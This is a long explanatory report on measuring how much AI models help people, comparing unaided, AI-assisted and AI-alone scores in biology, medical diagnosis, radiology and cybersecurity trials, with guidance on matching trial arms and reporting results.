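Either way, models help novices a lot. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without. Scores are generally low because many questions ask for every correct statement in a list, and one mistake means no credit.

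Models helped on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task depended on, so a model had less to add.

#### The models on their own

On most of the sets with available data, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who could use models. The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues single out.

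| Task set | Novices with models | AI alone | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.183 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average of the models) | −0.002 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | −0.067 |

Choosing the best model after seeing the scores overstates the AI's accuracy. Suppose five models are all truly 45% accurate, and each answers 40 questions, the number in the molecular biology set. If their mistakes were unrelated, the top scorer would, on average, score about 9 points above its real accuracy. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so the bias would be smaller. It could explain a small gap but not one of 24 points. The choice of model affects the comparison on the pathogen test, where novices matched the average model. Novices could not have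 known beforehand which model would do best.

The comparison favoured the novices in another respect. On the written sets, each model answered from one plain prompt, with no worked examples. The novices had several models, a tool that wrote research reports from the web, ordinary web search and up to an hour and a half for most questions. They still scored only about half as high as the best model on the molecular biology test. Novices could have copied a single model's answer to every question, so they must have lost points by prompting badly, trusting the wrong model or changing good answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices relied on the models too little, as discussed in the next section.

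On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the average model scored only 0.107, and the novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured tasks.

The evidence for that is thin. The set had 18 questions and one participant for each, so 0.278 corresponds to five right answers and 0.211 to about four. The confidence interval for five out of 18 runs from roughly 10% to 53%. Some participants also found questions from the set posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Web search may therefore have given the novices help that the models, with their single prompt, could not get.

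Ten people produced all the assisted scores in the table. The researchers paid them by the hour, with no reward for accuracy, which gave them less reason to cheat but perhaps also less reason to get the best answer they could from a model.

All of these tasks took place on a computer, so the studies could test an AI alone, which isn't possible for laboratory work that a chatbot can't do by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which novices worked in physical laboratories with either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. Novices with models did better on 16 of 17 steps, but they had no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, which was completing a full set of core tasks. A high score on written questions therefore does not show that a person with the same model could do the practical work.

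### Whether these were experts working with the same AI

None of these results is a case of AI outperforming experts who use the same AI, though people often cite them as such alongside the physician trials.

| Study | People | AI that the people used | AI working alone | Unaided arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | mostly undergraduates | chat assistant with three Claude models | 12 configurations of the same models, up to three attempts each | none |
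| Xi and colleagues | mostly students | whichever models each team chose | two teams' own agents | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | novices | several models and web search | single models, one prompt on written sets | web search only |

Of the 41 players in the campus study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. Only three rated their knowledge as expert, while 22 rated it as novice or none. Players who reported knowing both security and AI well generally scored highest, so a team of professionals would probably have scored higher with the assistant than the average team did.

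Xi and colleagues classify the entrants to the CSAW track as science and technology students without specialised security training. The human-in-the-loop teams also did not all use the same AI. About 58% used a Claude model and 37% a GPT model, in versions ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and some used several models. A performance gap between one of these teams and another team's agent could therefore come from the people, the model or the agent's design.

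Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without AI, so the study doesn't show how those experts would have scored with a model. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except models and colleagues. Novices with models had far more time per question and beat the experts on three of the four question sets where both had scores. On the molecular biology test, the experts scored 0.325, higher than the assisted novices but well below the best model's 0.492.

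The novices' results don't show how well experts would do with the same models. In Basque and colleagues' study of reverse engineering, novices gained far more from a model than experts did. Experts start from a higher score and may ask better questions, but they may also be more inclined to overrule the model when it is right, as the physicians and security analysts sometimes were.

The mismatches between the arms favour the AI in the hacking competition and the people in the biology study. The best campus agent had better tools than the players, which widens the gap. The biology novices had more resources than the models they competed with, which should have narrowed the gap, but the best models still came out ahead on most sets. The biology study is therefore better evidence that people can fail to use much of what a model offers, although it shows this only for beginners. Later sections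 describe how to match the arms so that the same test could be run on professionals.

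## Elicitation and reliance: how assisted experts lose the AI's advantage, and how it is recovered

When people score lower than the AI they are using, either they never got the AI's best answer, which is an elicitation loss, or they got it and didn't use it well, which is a reliance loss. Better questions or a better interface can reduce elicitation losses. To reduce reliance losses, people need some way of knowing when the AI is right.

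Together the two losses make up the assistance gap:

assistance gap = (AI-alone score − score of the answers people obtained) + (score of the answers people obtained − people's final score).

The first bracket is the elicitation loss. The second is the reliance loss, which is negative if people improve on what the AI gave them. Researchers can find the middle quantity by checking the chat logs to see whether the correct answer appeared, and then whether the person adopted it.

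### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues kept the logs needed to do this for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). In 2024 they recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a student develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

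Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 (from Meta, which anyone can download) and Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to each model, 60 times per scenario.

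The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while chatbot users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

For the medical conditions, the logs show where the difference arose. The figures in the last column are minimums, calculated as if every group of chatbot users had reached the 34.5% ceiling.

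| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Elicitation loss (points) | Reliance loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29 | at least 31 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32 | at least 32 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 18 | at least 38 |

On average, users lost about 26 points because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more because one came up but they left it out of their answer. If users had listed every condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have scored about 69%. The control group scored at most about 48%, judging from the odds ratio.

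Users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. On average, the chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Users therefore did only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

To study the elicitation loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

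Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a second language model, which they instructed to play the patient and consult the chatbot. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people but still about 34 percentage points below the models alone. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from passing a case through a conversation, where the chatbot learns only what the user mentions.

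The participants were laypeople acting out an illness for a fixed payment of £2.25, and the models date from 2024. A physician would probably leave out fewer important facts and choose better among the suggestions, so both losses should be smaller in trials of experts.

### Thin prompts in a hacking contest

In the campus hacking contest, where the best autonomous agent outscored all but one human team, the chat logs suggest that players lost the AI's advantage mainly through poor elicitation. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from 38 players. Before the contest, 80% of the players surveyed expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine ideas with it. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

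Players with more AI experience used recognised prompting techniques more often, such as leading the model through a problem in steps. These techniques had a prevalence of 66% among experienced players and 23% among less experienced ones. The experienced players succeeded in 62% of their tasks, and the less experienced in 27%. The less experienced players also ran into more AI errors, including 91% of the cases in which the model's safety rules blocked a request. For example, the model refused when one of them asked for a target's social security number.

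The best players also gave the model information it could not see. One high-scoring team told the model that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, and included intermediate results in later prompts.

Some of the weakest teams kept asking the assistant to solve a whole challenge in the hope of a better answer, a habit Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". Asking a model the same question several times can help if each attempt starts afresh, because the most common answer is more reliable than any single one. But these teams stayed in one conversation, so the earlier failures were still in the model's context at each new attempt. They succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices in general.

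Players rejected fewer than 1% of the model's suggested commands, and typically pasted the result back 23 seconds after receiving a command. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought such players were merely carrying messages between the AI and the computer. On hard challenges, players with little security knowledge kept pursuing an approach that could not work. The same reviewer also saw this failure in the autonomous agents' logs.

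Prompting skill may not explain the whole difference in success rates. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking players how many security challenges they had solved with AI, and people who have solved many are probably better at hacking too. One researcher labelled all the messages, then relabelled 50 logs three weeks later and agreed only moderately with their earlier labels.

### Radiologists who saw every prediction

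Researchers can remove the elicitation loss by showing the AI's answer to everyone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several diseases. The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities for some cases but not others. Separately, they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had, for some cases but not others.

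Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The researchers measured it as the chance that a reader gives a patient with the disease a higher probability of disease than a patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. Complementarity was therefore possible, but the gain over the AI alone was small.

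The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's by about 18% of the average distance between the two, but on average the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped the radiologists when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. It hurt when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologists had been confident without the AI that the disease was absent. Someone who correctly combined the AI's probabilities with their own judgment would give useless advice no weight, so seeing it would never make them do worse on average.

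#### How the radiologists weighted the AI

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's figure with their own reading. Their model uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds of the final reading = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds of the radiologist's own reading).

Both weights would be 1 for a radiologist who combined the evidence correctly. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance automation neglect.

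Under-reliance alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made people perform worse, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best answer. The model fitted the data only after the researchers added a second mistake by the radiologists, who treated the AI's reading as separate evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 40% while the AI puts it at 30%. Both estimates probably reflect the same faint shadow, so a sensible combined figure would be between 30% and 40%. But the AI's 30% is well above the 10% base rate, so by itself it looks like new evidence for the disease. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises from 40% to about 50%, even though the AI's estimate was lower.

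The radiologists were well informed about the AI. They had seen its performance figures and 50 example cases, and had to pass a comprehension test before they could begin. Only 16% of those who answered a closing survey considered the AI inaccurate. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that carelessness was not the problem.

Unlike a chatbot, the 2019 classifier gives a number without reasons, and a radiologist cannot question it. An explanation might have shown whether the AI was responding to the same shadow as the radiologist or to something the radiologist had missed.

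### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite on average, but physicians using a chatbot can also rely on it too much. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians in Pakistan.

NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, describes a randomised comparison of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot. The physicians exposed to flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

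Bad advice therefore still misled these physicians after twenty hours of training, but the trial does not show how much it lowered their scores. The comparison group received correct suggestions, which presumably raised its scores, so some of the difference would remain even if physicians had ignored every wrong suggestion. A third group without AI would distinguish between the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice.

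Under-reliance and over-reliance can occur together. A reviewer who can't tell when the AI is right will reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. In the phishing trial, analysts rejected 14% of the agent's correct verdicts and accepted about half of its wrong ones. Urging such reviewers to trust the AI either more or less would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

### A workflow that shows every clinician the AI's answer

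One way to reduce both losses is to have the AI follow a set procedure instead of leaving the clinician to direct the conversation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) did this without retraining the model, by giving GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions. The clinician pastes in the case, the model and the clinician each analyse it, and the model then writes a synthesis that lists where they agree and disagree and comments on each diagnosis.

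Everett and colleagues tested this in December 2024 and January 2025 with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The study used the six cases and scoring scheme from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial. In one arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own (AI first). In the other, 43 physicians answered with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers after seeing its output (AI second). Their initial answers provided the unaided score.

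| | Unaided | Assisted | Uplift | Gap if AI alone scores 87% | Gap if AI alone scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 75% | 85% | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| AI second | 75% | 82% | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The uplift was statistically significant in both arms, with intervals of 4.7 to 15 points in the AI-first arm and 4.0 to 9.6 points in the AI-second arm. The table has two columns for the gap because Everett and colleagues report two AI-alone scores, 87% in their main comparison and 90% in their summary. The 90% is apparently a rounded median. With either score, the gap is much smaller than the 14 to 16 points in Goh and colleagues' trial.

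The physicians came close to the AI's score, and the difference from the AI alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). But the AI-alone score rests on 30 answers, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two workflows, not to show that physicians equalled the AI. Everett and colleagues state that clinicians with AI did not perform better than AI alone.

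Experts who matched the AI would close the assistance gap, but complementarity would require them to outperform it. Physicians in the AI-first arm spent an average of ten and a half minutes on each case, and on the trial's measure they did not improve on the AI's first answer. In practice, though, a physician would also be responsible for the decision.

#### Which loss the workflow removed

Most of the improvement over the earlier trial probably came from better elicitation. The researchers had already written the instructions, and a facilitator showed every physician how to copy the complete case into the system. In the AI-first arm, the AI-alone score came from a sample of the analyses the physicians had received. This design left almost no elicitation loss, so the remaining gap of 2 to 5 points is a reliance loss.

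In the AI-second arm, seeing the physicians' answers made the AI more likely to repeat them, and so less able to correct them. This happened even though the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each arm. The model's diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not.

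A model that has seen what the physician wrote before doing its own analysis can give the physician a worse answer than it otherwise would. This is an elicitation problem, and a simple fix would be to run the model's analysis in a separate conversation first.

In the AI-second arm, 52 answers improved and 12 got worse after the physician saw the AI's output. These counts cover the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient most directly. The changes are measured from the physician's answer, not the AI's, so they can't be used in the override condition.

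The trial had no arm with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show that the new workflow caused the improvement over the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tailored system, since the unaided and AI-alone scores were similar across the two trials. But the physicians in the new trial also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The AI-second physicians also had a second chance at each case, and some might have improved their answers without AI.

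The AI-alone score could also be too low. The researchers set up the model to propose seven next steps, but the scoring allowed only three, so they scored the first three it listed. They had not told it to put the best ones first.

### Training, warnings and feedback

Training in AI use is the most obvious remedy for weak prompts, but trials that isolate its effect are hard to find. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) is a registered trial in which every doctor first completes at least 10 hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and checking the output. Some then work with the chatbot and others with standard resources only. This design can show whether trained doctors gain from the chatbot, but not how much of the gain comes from the training, because no untrained doctors use the chatbot. It would also need an AI-alone arm to show whether trained doctors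 reach the model's score.

Warnings address reliance instead. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one on 72 physicians with AI training, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus a traffic-light colour and a rating for each recommendation, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different developers. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

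This suggests physicians can use a signal that marks doubtful answers. But the signal came from other AI models, so a system that combined all four models might achieve much of the same gain without a physician. A fair AI-alone arm would include the checking models.

The trial's error rate also favours warnings, because overriding an AI is far more likely to help when half of its answers are wrong than when only a few are. Warnings that helped in this trial could lower scores with a more accurate AI if they also led physicians to reject its good advice.

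The third remedy is feedback on whether answers were right. Berger and colleagues found the best average when feedback was combined with AI explanations, and that average would amount to complementarity if it held. But its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 in Hedges' g, and it draws on only 24 of the 370 comparisons. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues argue that these figures may understate the benefit of learning. Most studies report average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before people have learned anything. Only three of the studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time.

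Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. Feedback helps when it is quick and accurate, as Berger and colleagues note, but many professions rarely get that kind. An analyst who wrongly dismisses a phishing email may never hear about it, and a doctor may not learn how a patient fared after leaving the hospital.

### Whether the gap is a fixable problem

One view is that the assistance gap comes from users' skill and the interface, so better training and design will close it. The evidence for this view is strongest on elicitation. Experienced AI users did much better in the campus contest, and in Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who received the model's full analysis scored within a few points of the model. Doctors in the first physician trial had to learn to question an unfamiliar tool as they used it. Few professionals will be unfamiliar with these tools for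 long, and software can increasingly gather the facts of a case without anyone typing them in.

On the other view, the gap will persist in some form because experts can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The radiologists had the AI's output and information it lacked, but still gained nothing on average. Their errors came from misjudging how the AI's evidence related to their own. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that any reliable combination requires knowing this relationship, and better prompts would not supply that knowledge.

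Both views predict that experts can improve until they match the AI, because anyone can match it by accepting all of its answers. If skill and interface are the whole problem, experts with good tools should then outscore the AI by adding what they know and correcting its mistakes. If experts can't recognise the mistakes, their scores should level off at or slightly below the AI's. Everett and colleagues' result fits the second prediction, but it comes from one hour of work on written cases that gave physicians no private information to add.

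Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to assign most X-rays either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined that prediction with their own reading, many more X-rays would be worth assigning to a radiologist working with the AI. Training could therefore be valuable if it teaches radiologists when the AI's reading adds information to their own.

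## Defensive uplift: what a trial without an AI-alone arm misses

Defensive uplift is how much AI improves the performance of people who protect systems or populations, such as security analysts. A trial that compares only assisted and unaided defenders can't show how much of the AI's ability the assisted group uses.

Suppose two security teams try different AI tools, and in both trials the analysts score 60 without the tool and 65 with it, a defensive uplift of 5 points. If the first team's tool scores 66 alone, its analysts have gained 5 of a possible 6 points. If the second team's tool scores 95 alone, its analysts have gained 5 of a possible 35, and better training, a new workflow or automation might recover much of the rest.

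### What each score tells a defender

A trial comparing AI-assisted defenders with unaided ones measures what users now gain from the current model in their existing workflow. A manager deciding whether to give analysts a chatbot needs that figure. The AI's lead over unaided defenders when it works alone measures what the organisation could gain by automating the task, which matters to managers who are free to automate and to anyone forecasting how defenders will perform in a few years.

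For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. One of them said that a trial shows how well people use an AI now, while safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it after several years of practice. An AI-alone score can't predict how well those future users will do, but it shows how much users still have to gain from the same model.

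Defenders' performance with AI can fall after a trial ends, so the assisted score is not a lower bound on their future performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that early gains may come from excitement about a new tool and fade with it, and that users may become complacent or lose skills they no longer practise.

Experts working with an AI can also achieve more than the AI-alone score suggests, because they may know things the AI doesn't or do useful work that the test does not score. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes hackathons in which teams from nine public organisations used AI models to scan published government code. They reported 407 weaknesses in a month, for £13,000 in model fees. One team ran the code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. A team member then checked every line,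 confirmed that each weakness was really exposed and dealt with the false positives. Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and covered by other safeguards. A test that counted only the weaknesses found would not measure this sorting or the repairs that followed.

The fees come to about £32 per weakness, excluding staff time. The hackathons had no team working without AI and no AI-only run, so it isn't possible to say how much the people or the models contributed.

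An AI-alone score can also overstate the gain from automation if people prepared the inputs. The government's published code had already passed security checks, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little further review. For private code, someone would have to check it first. The physician trials have the same problem, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts in the written cases.

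Trials can also miss some of the benefits of human work in the unaided and assisted arms. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent. They worked faster with the agent and recovered better when they got stuck, but nobody scored whether the reproductions were correct. According to the paper, the measure also misses some benefits of reproducing results by hand. The trial was small and all five participants were co-authors, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gain.

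### Measuring attack one way and defence another

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the offence-defence balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. To find out whether a new model shifts that balance, evaluators need to measure how much it improves each side, using the same method for both. In 2026, prominent evidence about attack came from AI agents working alone, while much of the evidence about defence came from people using AI.

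The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. An agent starts with no login details and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not deliberately built in an attack route, and no person helped the agents.

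AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

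AISI had earlier paid for a study of that question. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The uplift on complete attacks was generally not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for participants with technical backgrounds.

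Better models account for only part of the apparent change, within a year, from AI giving attackers little help to AI taking over company networks. The older model did fail on a range that its successors solved. But the participants in Aguirre and colleagues' trial used earlier models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with safeguards on and a person doing the work.

Evidence about defence is often older and depends even more on people. SecurityBrief UK describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven a month each. Most were about routine, lower-risk tasks such as interpreting technical alerts and editing text. Comparing those analysts with the agents on Zero Energy would not separate progress in AI from the difference between a chatbot and an agent that works alone for hours.

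#### An invented example

Suppose evaluators test an old model and a new one on attack and defence. The attack score is the percentage of test networks compromised, and the defence score is the percentage of recorded intrusions caught in time.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, agent alone | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Attack, people with AI | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Defence, agent alone | 30 | 70 | +40 |
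| Defence, people with AI | 50 | 55 | +5 |

An evaluator who tests attack with agents and defence with assisted people would report that the new model improves attack by 40 points and defence by 5, which would look like a large gain for attackers. Swapping the two methods would give the opposite result. If both sides use agents, or both use assisted people, the model helps them equally.

The mixed comparison can still be a useful forecast. If criminals let agents run unsupervised while companies require an analyst to approve every step, unsupervised agents will face assisted people, and defenders will fall behind. But the cause would be the defenders' workflow, since the model is no better at attack than at defence. Restricting the model and redesigning the defenders' work address different problems, and only the matched comparisons show which one an organisation has.

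#### Testing both sides together

Tests can also put attack and defence agents under the same rules. In experiments separate from the contest described earlier, *Cybersecurity AI* reports on agents that attacked and defended against live opponents, with points for keeping services running. When a defence counted only if the service stayed available, defenders' success rates did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers first broke in. The agents had 15 minutes, so attacks with several stages often ran out of time. An attack like the one on Zero Energy, which took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours, would not have finished within that limit.

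Evaluators should also use the same definition of success for attackers and defenders. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that in research on attacks against AI models, an attack counts if it works once under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. Different definitions can give very different scores for the same contest. Suppose a defender stops 90% of attempts, and each attacker makes five independent attempts. Attackers then succeed in 10% of attempts, but 41% of attackers succeed at least once, because the chance of stopping all five attempts is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Either count can be right for a given purpose, as long as it is used for both sides.

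### Matching the AI in all three arms

Within a single trial, an assistance gap shows how people use an AI only if the assisted and AI-alone arms have the same model version, tools, information, time, budget and number of attempts. The AI-alone prompt must also be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

If the AI-alone arm uses a different model version from the participants, the gap between them combines what people did with the AI and the difference between the two models. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers added Claude Opus 4 to the novices' choices after it came out during the trial, so not all novices had the same models. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update, and no longer had access to the earlier version. Safeguards are part of the version too. Half of the people with AI in Aguirre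 and colleagues' trial met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. An AI-alone arm without safeguards would make the participants look less skilled than they were.

If the AI working alone has better tools, as the best agent did in the campus hacking contest, or better information, part of the gap is the value of those advantages. A mismatch can also be accidental. A faulty router setting on Zero Energy let agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). People who had to break in from outside would have faced a harder task.

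**Time and budget.** An AI's score can rise steeply with its computing budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete when allowed 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times as many.

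A trial can't give people and a model equal time and equal money at once. That run took the model more than 15 hours and cost $168, which would pay an expert charging $100 an hour for less than two hours. Researchers have to choose whether to hold time or money equal, and should report the other.

If an AI has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each try, and it gets three independent tries with any success counting, its expected score is 66%. That score is fair in a hacking contest, where a server confirms the right answer. An analyst reading an alert has no such server, so if three attempts give three different answers, somebody has to choose one. An AI-alone score for defensive work should therefore count the first answer or use a rule set in advance, such as a majority vote.

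Researchers overstate what the AI can do if they try ten prompts on the test cases and report only the best result, just as they do if they pick the best model after seeing the results. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on separate practice cases.

A matched AI-alone arm may understate what automation can do, since a real automated system could use tools or budgets that no analyst's chatbot has. Researchers can use the matched score to measure how much people add or lose when they use the AI, and report a second AI-alone score for the best system available to show what automation could offer.

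### What a trial should report

A reader who wants to know how much an AI helps defenders needs the following:

- Scores for the unaided, assisted and AI-alone arms on the same cases, with the same scoring and a confidence interval for each difference.
- The override rates d and f, meaning the share of the AI's wrong answers that people correct and the share of its right answers that they spoil, along with the number of cases behind each.
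- The time each arm takes per case, and what the AI costs to run.
- Errors weighted by the harm they do, with weights fixed before the trial.
- The model's name and version, the dates of the trial, and the resources the unaided arm could use.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* supports much of this list. It recommends fixed model versions, saved chat logs, prompts that other researchers can inspect, and scoring criteria registered before data collection. It also offers a standard sentence for reporting results that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and the comparison. A further clause could give the score of the AI working alone.

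A trial needs to describe its unaided arm because it has become hard to keep participants from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI features and that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. If the unaided group uses AI anyway, the measured uplift shrinks.

The AI-alone score in Bono's phishing trial can be reconstructed only because he published analysts' accuracy separately for the agent's right and wrong verdicts. But the correction rate d is hard to estimate when the AI is good. If 50 analysts each judge 20 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, only 50 of the 1,000 judgements concern wrong answers. If analysts correct half of those, the 95% interval for d runs from about 36% to 64%, even if the judgements are independent. If they spoil 10% of the 950 right answers,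 the interval for that rate is only about 2 points either way. Researchers can measure d more precisely by planting extra errors, as Bono did, but these may not resemble natural ones.

An average over a whole session can also hide changes within it. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, compared 80 online workers with two automated defenders in a 40-round game. Each round, the defender protected one of six cloud systems while an attacking program chose one to target. The automated defenders did better in rounds 11 to 20, and people did better in the other rounds, including the last ten, when the attacker had mostly stopped choosing at random.

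The score was the share of data value that stayed safe, and the attacker could take at most one system per round. If all six systems were equally valuable, a defender who guessed wrong every time would still score 83%. This narrow range kept the gaps between scores small. Aref and colleagues caution that their human and automated defenders were not arms of one randomised trial, so the game does not establish which defends better.

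### The case against requiring an AI-alone arm

Unlike most recent guidance, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends all three arms. None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for an AI-alone arm, and the one on consistent scoring mentions only people's work with and without AI. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, 15 of them randomised trials comparing people who had AI with people who didn't. None of the nine solutions they collected from those researchers involves testing the AI alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, uses three groups, all made up of people. One group plans with the model from the start, one plans without it, and one plans without it and then revises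 with it.

The first reason for leaving out an AI-alone arm is expense, as uplift studies already cost a great deal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the Active Site laboratory trial mentioned earlier. In that trial, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions each, or up to about 24,000 hours of laboratory work in total.

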